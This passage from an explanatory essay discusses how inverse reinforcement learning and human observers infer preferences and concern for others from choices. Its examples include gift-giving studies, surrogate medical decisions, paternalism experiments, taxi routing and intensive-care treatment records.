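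A second experiment tested whether the inferred preferences were good enough to help someone. It used a kitchen based on Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver soup together. Three simulated cooks took part, two at a time. One of the three got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and might for instance block a colleague's way to the pot.

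After inferring the cooks' preferences from 1,000 recorded games, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one cook with an AI partner. The partner pursued the inferred own reward of the cook it replaced, plus the inferred own reward of the remaining cook multiplied by a new λ, which they could set anywhere from hostile to altruistic. They then compared how the remaining cook fared with how the same cook would have fared if the partner had known everyone's true rewards. Lower numbers are better in every column:

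| Method | Error in λ | Error in own rewards | Error in partner's behavior | Error in remaining cook's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying recorded behavior | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With data from three pairs, the two-step method produced partners that were almost as helpful or harmful as intended, although it had never observed an altruistic cook. With MAMQL, raising the partner's λ did not improve the remaining cook's welfare and sometimes reduced it. MAMQL estimated the cooks' λ about as well as the two-step method did from one pair, but it made larger errors about what they wanted for themselves, and a partner that gives a lot of weight to the wrong reward will work hard for something the cook does not want.

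Copying the recorded behavior came closer to the ideal partner's actions than MAMQL did, and yet it left the remaining cook worse off.

### Doubts about the assumptions

All of these players were simulated, and their concern for one another took exactly the form the methods assume. We therefore cannot judge from these experiments how well the methods would work on people, whose concern may take other forms.

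The assumption that each person has the same λ toward everyone is doubtful. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose it for simplicity and say that it can be relaxed. Suppose the woman has λ = 1 toward her sister but does not care what her friend drinks (λ = 0). She then effectively prefers tea by 1 with her sister and coffee by 1 with her friend. An analyst who assumes a single λ divides this difference of 2 by the 3 units between the guests' tastes and gets λ = 0.67. The analyst also concludes that her own preference for coffee is only 0.33, a third of its true value. The model fits both records perfectly, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from them.

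The analyst can discover the mistake by observing her when she is alone. The mistaken model predicts that she will make coffee 58 percent of the time, but she will actually make it 73 percent of the time. Once the analyst knows her own taste, each guest's record gives a separate λ. This works only if she sometimes chooses purely for herself, which may be rare for someone who cooks for a family every night.

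Even infants seem to expect people's concern for others to depend on their relationship. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed 14- and 15-month-olds a character who was helped by one character and hindered by another. Judging by how long they looked at what came next, the infants expected the helper to help the same character again in a new situation, but did not expect it to help a new character. In further experiments, infants used a helper's choices among several characters to infer whose needs it would put first.

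Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that people know each other's own rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and point out that otherwise people's behavior would change as they learned them. The method relies on this assumption because it uses the sister's own choices to interpret the woman's. If the sister preferred coffee by 2 but the woman mistakenly believed that the sister liked tea, the calculation with the two guests would give λ = −3 even though the woman's true λ is 1.

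The formula also has no term for duty or payment, though both are part of effective reward. A waitress might bring her customers what they like entirely for the wages and tips. An analyst using this model would see that her choices follow each customer's taste and conclude that she has a high λ.

### How people infer concern for others

People constantly judge who cares about whom, often from a single action. Psychologists explain this ability with a theory called *inverse planning*. They propose that observers have a rough model of how people choose actions to reach their goals, and use it to work backward from an action to the goals that would have made it sensible. Inverse planning is essentially IRL as a model of how observers think.

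Powell (2022), in *Adopted Utility Calculus*, proposes that in infants' first concept of a social bond, one person is attached to another to the extent that she consistently takes on the other's goals and needs. Powell argues that this concept could explain how infants reason about imitation, fairness and social groups, without assuming that they have an innate moral sense or a general preference for similar people.

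In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) tested inverse planning with short animations of a large and a small character in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small character always wanted to reach one of these objects. The large character, which could push the small one, had either a social goal or its own goal of reaching the flower or the tree. In the model, a large character with a social goal gets a reward equal to the small character's expected reward times a weight, minus the effort of moving. It is a helper if the weight is positive and a hinderer if the weight is negative. The observer has to infer both characters' goals at once.

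Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each cut off at four different points, and chose among four goals for the large character: flower, tree, helping or hindering. Ullman and colleagues compared their answers with the predictions of the inverse planning model and of a simpler model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the characters. Overall, the two models correlated similarly with people's judgments, at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for visual cues. The gap was wider for telling helping from hindering, at 0.73 for inverse planning and 0.44 for visual cues.

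The cue model also failed to generalize. Half of the scenarios included a boulder that the large character could move. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the model to the scenarios without a boulder, they found a correlation of only 0.42 on the scenarios with one. A helper may push someone forward, clear a path or step aside. These actions look quite different on screen, but they all improve the other character's chances of success.

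People's judgments sometimes differed from the inverse planning model's. In one scenario, the small character was already close to the flower when the large one came up, pushed it one step closer and left for the tree. People saw this as strong evidence of helping, but under the model it was not, because the small character would probably have reached the flower anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others toward goals they are unlikely to reach, which the model also cannot explain. An analyst who assumes that concern for others always leads to efficient help could therefore miss some of it.

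Real concern can also fail to show in behavior. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, used Ullman and colleagues' model to animate a robot that wanted to help a cube of cheese reach a colored tile. When the robot acted on its goals, it looked indifferent, because the cheese soon reached its tile without needing help and the robot went off to its own tile. Chandra and colleagues then had a computer search for animations that would convince an observer of the characters' intentions. In one of their studies, viewers of these animations were nine times more likely to recognize the relationship between the characters. Similarly, if the woman and her sister both liked tea, the woman would make it whether or not she cared about her sister.

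Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, studied a situation much like the shared teapot. Alice picks one of two candies, and both she and Bob receive the candy she picks. The situation involves four facts: which candy Alice prefers, which one she thinks Bob prefers, whether the two are friends, strangers or enemies, and which candy she picks. They told 80 participants three of these facts and asked them to judge the fourth, in 22 different combinations.

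The model gives Alice one weight for her own enjoyment and another for Bob's, which is positive if he is her friend and negative if he is her enemy. It uses her beliefs about what Bob likes, which may be wrong. An observer who knows their relationship can infer Alice's own taste from her choices. If she picks the candy she thinks her friend Bob prefers, she may be doing it for him, so the choice is weak evidence of what she likes. If she picks the other candy, she probably likes it a good deal. If Bob is her enemy, picking the candy she thinks he prefers is the stronger evidence of her own taste.

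The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' average judgments, against 0.71 for a version that ignored the relationship. Jern and Kemp then examined the model's errors and added three assumptions: that people care more about a friend's enjoyment than their own, wish strangers well, and put their own enjoyment ahead of spiting an enemy. This raised the correlation to 0.96, but that figure is weaker evidence for the model than the original 0.91 because the assumptions came from the same data. The assumptions are still informative about the participants, who evidently started with firm expectations about λ in each kind of relationship. These could explain why people need so much less evidence than Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem requires.

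People can also estimate how much weight someone else gives to their welfare. In Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides's *Rational inferences about social valuation* (2023), participants saw a partner choose twice between money for the partner and money for the participant, and then predicted the partner's choices in five other cases. If a partner passes up $12 so that you can have $31, and does not choose at random, then λ, the weight the partner gives to your welfare relative to their own, must be at least 12/31, or about 0.39. The same partner may or may not pass up $27 so that you can have $30, which takes a λ of at least 0.9. A partner who takes $1 when you could have had $35 has a λ below 0.03.

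Across two studies with 200 people, participants' estimates matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Participants also reported more anger at partners whose choices implied a lower weight, even when the total payoffs were the same. Participants knew that the partners were computer-generated and no real money was involved, so the studies test how people reason about concern, not how accurately they detect it in others.

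A relationship can influence behavior in ways that λ does not capture. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that coworkers may be strongly invested in each other's success and still be on formal terms. They studied intimacy, which in their model reduces the discomfort of actions that leave people exposed to each other, such as biting from the same burrito or sharing a bed. The model values a joint action as the pair's desire for the outcome minus the effort and this discomfort.

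In six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about two people and judged how much the pair wanted something, how close they were or what obstacles they faced. In one story, a pair at a food truck could walk away, fetch a knife to divide a burrito or bite from the same one. Participants took sharing as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food when the two were on formal terms, since they had put up with more discomfort to get it. When the two were close, participants took *not* sharing as stronger evidence that the pair did not want the food.

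Chen and colleagues used a language model to list what else the pair could have done and to rate each option for effort and exposure. They then fitted their own model to the judgments. Its predictions for stories left out of the fitting correlated at about 0.99 with the average judgments in each condition. The correlations are so high partly because they compare averages over many people and stories. A version without the discomfort term barely distinguished between formal and close relationships. After looking at the model's errors, Chen and colleagues also changed how it weighs alternatives, although the change did not affect the judgments about desire.

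A more basic limitation is that the model treats two people as a single decision-maker with one shared desire, so it cannot separate their preferences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where someone goes along reluctantly. If one person wanted the burrito and the other took a bite to be polite, the model could not represent the difference.

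## How well choices made for others reflect what those others want

A shop that knew which packets of coffee and tea the woman had bought for her sister could leave them out when estimating her own taste. It might also hope to learn the sister's taste from them. But the woman has to guess what her sister likes, and she may have her own reasons for preferring one present to another. Her choice then maximizes

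V(x) = E[r_B(x)] + m(x)

Here r_B(x) is the own reward that the beneficiary would get from option x. E stands for the expected value under the actor's beliefs, which is the average over everything she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. The last term, m(x), covers her other motives, such as the price or the wish to seem thoughtful. (The formula gives the sister's reward a concern weight of 1. A smaller λ would shrink the first term.)

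If the shop treats the presents as the sister's own choices, it attributes the whole of V to her. Suppose again that the sister prefers tea by 2 units and that β = 1:

| What the woman believes and wants | V favors | Share of tea |
|---|---|---|
| She knows her sister's taste and has no other motive | Tea by 2 | 88% |
| She thinks it 70% likely that her sister prefers tea by 2, and 30% likely that she prefers coffee by 2 | Tea by 0.8 | 69% |
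| She has the same doubts, and finds tea a dull present, which counts against it by 1 | Coffee by 0.2 | 45% |

In the second row, the woman's doubts make her sister's preference look less than half as strong as it is. In the third row, the shop gets the sister's favorite drink wrong. More purchases would give the shop a more precise estimate of V, but would not show how much of V comes from each term.

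### What gifts are worth to their recipients

If a woman pays $20 for a book, we can usually conclude that she values it at $20 or more, unless she bought it as a present for her sister, in which case the price doesn't tell us what the book is worth to either of them. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) measured the gap between what gifts cost and what they are worth to the people who receive them. In January 1993, 86 Yale students estimated what their holiday gifts had cost and how much they would have been willing to pay for them, leaving aside sentimental value. On average, they estimated that the gifts had cost $438 and said they would have paid $313. In March, 58 students answered a second survey about individual gifts, which asked how much cash they would have found just as good as each gift.

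The average ratio of value to cost, which Waldfogel calls the yield, was 66 percent in the first survey and 87 percent in the second. People tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel argues that the truth lies in between. The second survey also asked who had given each gift. The yields here leave out cash and gift certificates:

| Giver | Number of gifts | Average yield | Standard deviation of yield | Share of gifts in cash or certificates |
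|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 98.8% | 82.0 | 6.1% |
| Significant other | 8 | 91.7% | 23.6 | 0% |
| Parent | 113 | 86.5% | 33.9 | 9.6% |
| Sibling | 49 | 86.2% | 36.1 | 5.8% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64.4% | 34.1 | 14.3% |
| Grandparent | 15 | 62.9% | 40.0 | 42.3% |

Friends' gifts had the highest average yield but also varied the most, so a single present from a friend is a less reliable guide to what the recipient wants than the average suggests. Grandparents' presents had the lowest yield, and grandparents were by far the most likely to give cash. Waldfogel's explanation is that givers who expect to choose badly leave the choice to the recipient. Cash gifts also help an analyst, because what the recipient buys with the money is her own choice.

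*Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (Principe and Eisenhauer, 2009) recounts how other economists disputed the finding that gifts lose value. In 1996, Solnick and Hemenway surveyed graduate students and staff at Harvard as well as members of the public, and found an average yield of 214 percent. Waldfogel replied that they had asked about only three gifts per person, so people probably thought of their favorites. Ruffle and Tykocinski later showed that the wording also mattered, since asking how much money would make people "equally happy", as Solnick and Hemenway had, produced higher values than Waldfogel's question about indifference. List and Shogren used an auction instead of a survey, and found yields of 121 to 135 percent among 36 students. Waldfogel's own later surveys gave 93 and 94 percent.

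Principe and Eisenhauer suspected that recipients were misjudging what their gifts had cost, so they had 105 students look up the actual prices. The students' guesses averaged $228, very close to the actual average of $225. The yield for presents other than cash and gift cards was 93 percent.

A yield of 100 percent may be the wrong standard, because people often value what they buy for themselves at more than its price. Waldfogel (2004), in *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, therefore compared gifts with the recipients' own purchases, and found that the purchases gave 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar. This suggests that most givers do reasonably well. But an analyst may still learn little about recipients from their gifts, since a box of chocolates has a high yield if nearly everyone likes it. Gifts can also reveal preferences that the recipient's own purchases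 do not, because, as Waldfogel points out, a giver may find something that the recipient did not know she would like.

### How well relatives predict medical choices

Medical researchers can test people's beliefs about each other more directly, by asking a patient which treatment she would want and asking a relative to predict her answer. The accuracy of these predictions matters because relatives often have to decide for patients who no longer can. In the United States, relatives are usually supposed to follow the *substituted judgment standard*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen.

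*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early research and found that surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, predicted the patient's wishes correctly about 68 percent of the time. A newer review of decisions involving dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), reports a similar median accuracy of 71 percent, with half of the results between 64 and 75 percent. Results ranged from 33 to 100 percent, but one study of only 14 patient-surrogate pairs produced both extremes. In that study, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description.

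These percentages can make surrogates look better informed than they are, because people often want the same thing. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over about three treatment decisions, and compared their predictions of their partners' answers with the partners' actual answers. Participants predicted an average of 1.9 of the three correctly. Of all participants, 95 percent wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to make decisions, 63 percent wanted resuscitation in their current health, and 59 percent would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. A stranger who gave the most common answer to each question would therefore have got about 2.2 right on average. Some of the difference may come from participants who answered "don't know".

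More than 80 percent of Meier and colleagues' participants thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who thought so were more often right, so an analyst could give confident surrogates' choices somewhat more weight. Whether discussing treatment beforehand helps is less clear. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant benefit. Some of the individual studies that Clayton and colleagues describe found that surrogates who had discussed treatment were more accurate, but others did not.

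An analyst could average out random mistakes by observing many surrogates, but surrogates also make systematic ones. They often assume that patients want what they themselves would want, and they overestimate how often patients want treatment. If the woman with the teapot believed that her sister's taste lay halfway between the truth and her own preference for coffee, she would act as if her sister preferred tea by 0.5, and buy tea 62 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. The analyst's estimate of the sister's taste would be skewed toward the woman's own, no matter how many purchases the analyst saw.

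### Taking risks for someone else

When the result of a choice is uncertain, the actor also has to judge how much risk the beneficiary would accept. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing the risks people take for others with those they take for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 such studies with 7,576 participants. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means that people took more risk for others:

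| Decisions | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.009 | −0.092 to 0.109 |
| Relationships | 0.554 | 0.285 to 0.823 |
| Medical | −0.267 | −0.430 to −0.105 |
| Financial | 0.010 | −0.099 to 0.120 |
| Financial, gains only | 0.163 | −0.003 to 0.328 |
| Financial, losses only | −0.264 | −0.507 to −0.022 |

The overall average is close to zero because people took more risks for others than for themselves in relationships, for example about asking someone out, and fewer in medicine. An analyst who took these choices at face value would overestimate people's willingness to take risks in relationships and underestimate it in medicine. The result for relationships is the largest, but all the studies behind it used or adapted the same set of scenarios, so it may not apply to other relationship decisions.

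The financial results fit a theory that people react less emotionally to risks that someone else will bear. When choosing for themselves, people tend to avoid risk when they could win money and take risks when they could lose it. Both tendencies seem weaker when they choose for others, although the result for gains narrowly missed statistical significance.

An earlier experiment with real money had a similar result. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017) recruited pairs of friends and had each person choose between a sure amount and a chance of winning £100, for themselves, for their friend and for a stranger. On a scale where 0 means indifference to risk and higher numbers mean more caution, the 99 people in the analysis averaged 0.60 for themselves, 0.55 for their friend and 0.36 for the stranger. The difference between choices for themselves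 and for their friend was not significant.

In the meta-analysis, who the recipient was made no significant difference overall. Batteux and colleagues conclude that people take less medical risk for someone close to them than for a stranger, but their estimates do not support this well. The effect was −0.260 for close recipients and −0.319 for strangers, and the second was not significant, probably because it came from only four results.

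All of these studies compare what people choose for others with what they choose for themselves, not with what the others would have chosen. If choosers and recipients come from the same population, the averages show roughly how far choices for others depart from what recipients want as a group, but they show nothing about any one recipient. Someone who picks a gamble for a complete stranger doesn't know that stranger's attitude to risk, so the choice contains no information about it.

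### Choosing something other than what one predicts

People do not always choose for others what they think those others would choose, so even an actor who knows the beneficiary very well may not choose what the beneficiary wants. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness. A burdensome treatment might restore the patient's health, or might leave the patient bedbound or unaware. Participants gave the lowest chance of recovery at which they would accept treatment for themselves, the lowest at which they would accept it for their partner, and the answer they thought their partner would give.

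Participants' predictions of their partner's choices did not differ significantly from the choices they made for themselves. When they decided for their partner, however, they accepted treatment at a chance of recovery 4.8 percentage points lower than they predicted their partner would. An analyst who assumed that participants chose what they believed their partner wanted would therefore misjudge the partner's wishes, even if those beliefs were correct. Participants who had discussed the subject with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, but they did not follow their predictions more closely.

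Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, interviewed 12 older couples who had made similar choices for each other. Nearly all of them said they meant to do what their partner would want, but they accepted more treatment for their partner than for themselves. They explained that they wanted to give their partner a better chance of living. When they were unsure of their partner's wishes, they also considered their partner's best interests and their own.

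Some surrogates don't try to follow the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict what a patient wants. Five said they would not use it because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Such decisions may serve the patient well, but an analyst should not read them as reports of what the patient wanted.

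### Motives of the giver

Gift-givers may also care what a present shows about them. Principe and Eisenhauer point out that someone who wants to look rich or generous may be content with an expensive present that the recipient does not value much, while a more altruistic giver may look for one that suits the recipient even if it is cheap. They also describe Camerer's 1988 theory that a present worth less to the recipient than it cost can signal that the giver wants a long-term relationship. An analyst who inferred the recipient's taste from such a present would be misled.

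Suppose an aunt has two nieces who both want the same novel, but she would like to give them different presents. She gives one the novel and the other a scarf, and an analyst infers that the nieces have different tastes. The aunt's motive is harder to correct for than a dislike of giving dull presents, because how much it adds to or subtracts from a scarf's appeal depends on what else she is buying.

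Even the decision to buy a present instead of giving money may have more to do with the giver than with the recipient. Principe and Eisenhauer found that only 7 of the 476 gifts in their survey were cash. They mention a social stigma against giving cash, especially between people who are close, and a theory that givers use presents to show how well they know the recipient.

### Choosing what others ought to want

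Another motive is the belief that the beneficiary would choose badly. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports an experiment in which some participants, called Choice Architects, decided which payments would be available to others, called Choosers. Each option combined a payment that day with one half a year later, and options that paid more early paid less in total. When one option paid nothing that day and 15 euros later, 15 percent of the Choice Architects withheld an option that paid 2 euros that day and 9 later, and 31 percent withheld one that paid 4 that day and 2 later. They could have sent the Choosers advice instead, and most believed their restrictions made the Choosers better off.

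The Choice Architects became slightly stricter when all the payments were in the future, which suggests that they disapproved of impatience in general. A common argument for such restrictions is that the prospect of immediate money tempts people into choices they regret, but if this had been the Choice Architects' reason, they should have relaxed the restrictions when no payment was immediate. They did take some account of what Choosers wanted, and were more lenient with those who said they were content with being impatient than with those who said they were unhappy about it.

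The restrictions also reflected the Choice Architects' own preferences. Ambuehl and colleagues reasoned that if people protect others from mistakes they make themselves, impatient Choice Architects would impose more patience. Patient Choice Architects would do so if people instead hold others to their own ideals. The results clearly supported the second explanation. Outside the laboratory game, people who drank less were also more supportive of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

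Choice Architects also wrongly expected Choosers to share their preferences. Their own tastes therefore affected both terms of V, through what they thought Choosers wanted and what they thought Choosers should have. An analyst who inferred the Choosers' preferences from these menus would mistake some of the Choice Architects' patience for the Choosers' own. Correcting the Choice Architects' beliefs about what Choosers wanted would remove only part of this error.

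### Actors who are still learning

People can get better at choosing for someone as they learn what she likes. Suppose the woman doesn't know at first which drink her sister prefers and buys tea half the time, but after ten packets she knows her sister's taste exactly and buys tea 88 percent of the time. After 20 packets, an analyst who weights them all equally will, on average, see tea 69 percent of the time and infer a preference of 0.8 instead of 2. After 100 packets, the estimate rises to about 1.7. An analyst who knew when she had learned her sister's taste could get a more accurate estimate by ignoring the first ten packets.

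*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyzes this problem for people who are still learning their own preferences, such as someone trying out film genres. The person sees how rewarding each choice was, while the observer sees only the choices. One of the two kinds of learner the paper considers is a *no-regret* learner, who may choose badly at first, but whose average missed reward from not always choosing the best option shrinks toward zero. The observer can learn which option is best for her by copying her latest choice, but in general cannot learn how much better it is than the others. For example, someone who always picks the same option has no regret whether the other options are worthless to her or just as good, so her choices don't show which is true.

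The second kind follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of her rewards that become accurate over time. Because she still picks the worse options now and then, her choices also show how much worse they are. An observer who uses the share of each option in all her past choices can then recover the rewards, up to a constant, with an error of at most

(2 / (β·κ)) × (sampling error + learning error)

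Sampling error is the difference between the shares the observer has seen and her actual choice probabilities. Learning error is the difference between those probabilities and the ones she would have if she knew her rewards. κ is the smallest share of any option, so the guarantee is weak if she rarely chooses one of the options. If her total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, observing a hundred times as many choices reduces this limit roughly tenfold.

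The paper does not discuss choices for other people, but part of its argument applies to them. The proof for the Boltzmann learner requires her estimates to approach some fixed reward, which could be her sister's. If she also has motives of her own that stay the same, the observer will eventually learn the sum of her sister's reward and those motives, which is V. The negative result also applies, since a woman who has found a tea her sister likes and buys it every time reveals almost nothing about how her sister would rank other teas.

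The assumption that her estimates become accurate is much harder to justify. The person in the paper's model observes her own reward, whereas a giver usually has to rely on the recipient's reaction. If the sister is equally polite about every present, the woman may never learn what her sister likes, and the learning error will not shrink however many presents the analyst observes. Even with honest reactions, someone who buys one birthday present a year provides only ten observations in a decade. A relative deciding about life support may choose only once, for a patient who can no longer say whether the choice was right.

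## What paid and delegated work reveals

Doctors also make decisions about life support as part of their job. Their pay, hospital protocols that narrow their options, and being near the end of a night shift can all affect what they decide, even though none of these has anything to do with what the patient wants.

### What goes into a worker's choice

We can write a worker's effective reward for choosing option x as

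R(x) = k·G(x) + P(x) − C(x) + T(x)

G(x) measures how well x serves the assigned goal, and k is how much the worker cares about that goal for its own sake, whether from duty or from concern for the beneficiary. P(x) is the pay she expects minus any sanctions, C(x) is the effort, and T(x) is her personal taste. Her own reward is only taste minus effort. When the office manager orders forty gray chairs, G might be the comfort of the staff, P a reprimand for going over budget, C the trouble of finding another supplier, and T her dislike of gray. IRL can at best recover the sum from her order.

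A worker with k = 0 can still serve the goal well if her pay depends on doing so. Economists call the difficulty of arranging this the *principal-agent problem*, where the agent is the worker. Her interests differ from the principal's, and the principal cannot see everything she does, so the principal has to base her pay on something measurable. She then has a reason to pursue the measure even where it departs from the goal.

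Suppose a company runs a telephone helpline and cares equally about answering calls quickly and solving callers' problems. A worker puts effort q into speed and effort s into solving problems. This costs her q²/2 + s²/2, and she cares about both parts of the job with k = 1. The phone system counts calls but cannot detect whether a caller's problem went away, so the company pays a bonus of 3 for each unit of q and nothing for s. She maximizes

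(q + s) + 3q − (q²/2 + s²/2)

and settles on q = 4 and s = 1. An analyst who assumes that she is pursuing the company's goal will conclude that the company cares four times as much about speed as about solving problems. An analyst who assumes that she is pleasing herself will conclude that she enjoys short calls. Both are wrong.

If the company could measure solved problems and paid the same bonus for them, she would put equal effort into both. Her behavior would then correctly show the priorities of the company, her principal, even if she did not share them. But it would still not show the priorities of the callers, who are the beneficiaries, since a company that dislikes paying refunds may not want what they want.

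### Taxi drivers

Some of the best-known data in IRL come from people at work. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, gave GPS loggers to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh and recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in three months. They chose taxi drivers for their expertise, and wanted to recommend to ordinary motorists the routes an efficient cabbie would take.

Their model gives every stretch of road a cost, a weighted sum of features such as its length, type, speed category, number of lanes and the turns that lead onto it. The probability that a driver takes a certain route to a known destination is proportional to exp(−cost), which is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes. Fitting the model means adjusting the weights until its expected feature totals match the drivers'. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month,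 the model should predict the same totals on average for the same trips.

Many patterns of driving would produce those totals. A model could match them by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and circling on the interstate for that one. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the probabilities with the highest entropy, which favor no route more than the totals require. They also let the weights vary with the time of day and added live reports of accidents, congestion and closures.

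They fitted the weights on 80 percent of the routes and tested them on the rest:

| Task | Learned costs | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next turn | 93.2% correct | 86.2% (turns that drivers made after the same stretch of road) |
| Predicting the whole route, counting a 90% overlap as a match | 61.0% matched | 44.0% (fastest route) |

The drivers evidently cared about more than travel time. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that the model also captures fuel efficiency, safety, reduced stress and familiarity. These benefit different people. The passenger and the driver both want to arrive safely. Fuel matters to whoever pays for it, which is usually not the passenger. Stress and familiarity matter mainly to the driver, since the passenger doesn't have to watch the road. Even a preference for speed is ambiguous, because the passenger may be late or the driver may want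 the next fare.

Fare rules complicate this further. A meter that charges by distance rewards detours, while a fixed charge at the start of each ride rewards short trips. Suppose a driver takes the highway instead of side streets on 73 percent of her trips with passengers. With β = 1, her effective preference for the highway is 1, but it could have several sources. The table assumes that a flat fare would remove any gain from the longer route, and that only her own taste and effort matter when she drives home alone:

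| Why she prefers the highway | Metered fare | Flat fare | Driving home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers' hurry (1.5) and the fare (0.5), less her own dislike of it (−1) | 73% | 62% | 27% |
| The fare (1) | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Her own taste (1) | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The three drivers look identical in a record of metered trips. A navigation device trained on any one driver's trips would recommend the highway to a motorist driving home, even though one of the three drivers avoids it when she can.

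Ziebart and colleagues pooled all 25 drivers and learned a single set of costs, without trying to separate these influences. Pooling tends to average out individual quirks, such as one driver's fear of a certain bridge, but not the effects of what the drivers had in common, such as similar fares and the job of carrying passengers. They also do not describe any record of when a passenger was aboard. They divided the GPS traces into trips by looking for stops, and found it hard to tell a passenger getting out from a long red light.

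Records of the same driver with and without passengers would help, much as a second guest helped to separate the woman's taste for coffee from her concern for her sister. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) used a year of such records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, which show about once a minute whether each taxi was occupied. It examined how drivers search for passengers and ranked the drivers by how little of the day their taxis were empty. A driver with an empty taxi has no passenger to please, so her route is much better evidence of her own aims. But those aims include income, and the best street for finding a passenger may be one she would never choose for its own sake. Her drive home after work would be a cleaner comparison, since she is no longer looking for passengers.

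Researchers often skip this step and assume that the preferences IRL learns are inherent to the driver, according to Zhang and Li, who also study taxi drivers. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) aims to offer routes that reflect "travelers' latent preferences". That description is reasonable when people drive themselves, but a taxi passenger is also a traveler, and someone else usually chooses the route.

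### Doctors in intensive care

Unlike taxi passengers, patients often cannot say what they want done. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that patients usually trust that a practitioner is trying to improve their health. Researchers who apply IRL to treatment records make much the same assumption.

The state in these studies is a set of measurements, such as blood pressure, urine output and blood lactate, and the action is a treatment. For patients with dangerously low blood pressure, the options might be a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a rapid dose of intravenous fluid, both or neither. The method is then used to infer a reward that would make the recorded treatments sensible. The result might suggest that doctors try to keep average blood pressure above 65 mmHg.

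Inferred goals can be wrong even when they predict behavior well. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) fitted two kinds of reward to 9,404 intensive-care stays. One could only rise or fall steadily with each measurement, and the other could also favor a middle range. Both matched about 75 percent of the doctors' actions, but they often implied opposite goals. The simpler one implied that doctors treating low blood pressure wanted to lower it further and preferred patients to be less conscious.

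Chang and colleagues rejected the simpler model because it contradicted clinical guidelines, whereas the more flexible one mostly agreed with them. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but they were judging the recovered reward by the medical profession's view of good treatment, so the test could not reveal a difference between that view and what patients want.

#### Removing unusual decisions

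Doctors make mistakes, and a method that assumes they don't may mistake an error for a goal. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to remove poor decisions before inferring the reward. They used records of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and grouped each set of patients' measurements into 200 states. The method has three steps:

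1. Infer a reward from all the recorded treatments.
2. Score each patient's course of treatment by how far the doctors' actions fell short, on average, of the best actions under that reward, and discard the lowest-scoring courses. In the main analysis, this was half of them.
3. Infer the reward again from the rest.

Removing these courses changed the recommended treatments in some states. The discarded courses were not significantly associated with death in the hospital for either disease, though Bovenzi and colleagues reply that other outcomes might show a connection. But they define a poor decision as one that departs from the consensus of the doctors in the data, so the method would also discard the treatment of a patient who had asked her doctor to do less than usual. It would also keep a harmful habit if every doctor in the hospital shared it.

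They also found that among hypotension patients, Black patients stood to gain more than White patients from standardized treatment, and single patients more than married ones. (In their introduction, they report the racial difference among sepsis patients instead, but their results do not support this.) They suggest that these groups receive worse care, which may be true. But they measured the gain with the inferred reward, so the result shows only that these patients' treatment departed further from common practice. It does not show that common practice would have made them healthier.

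#### Explaining unusual decisions

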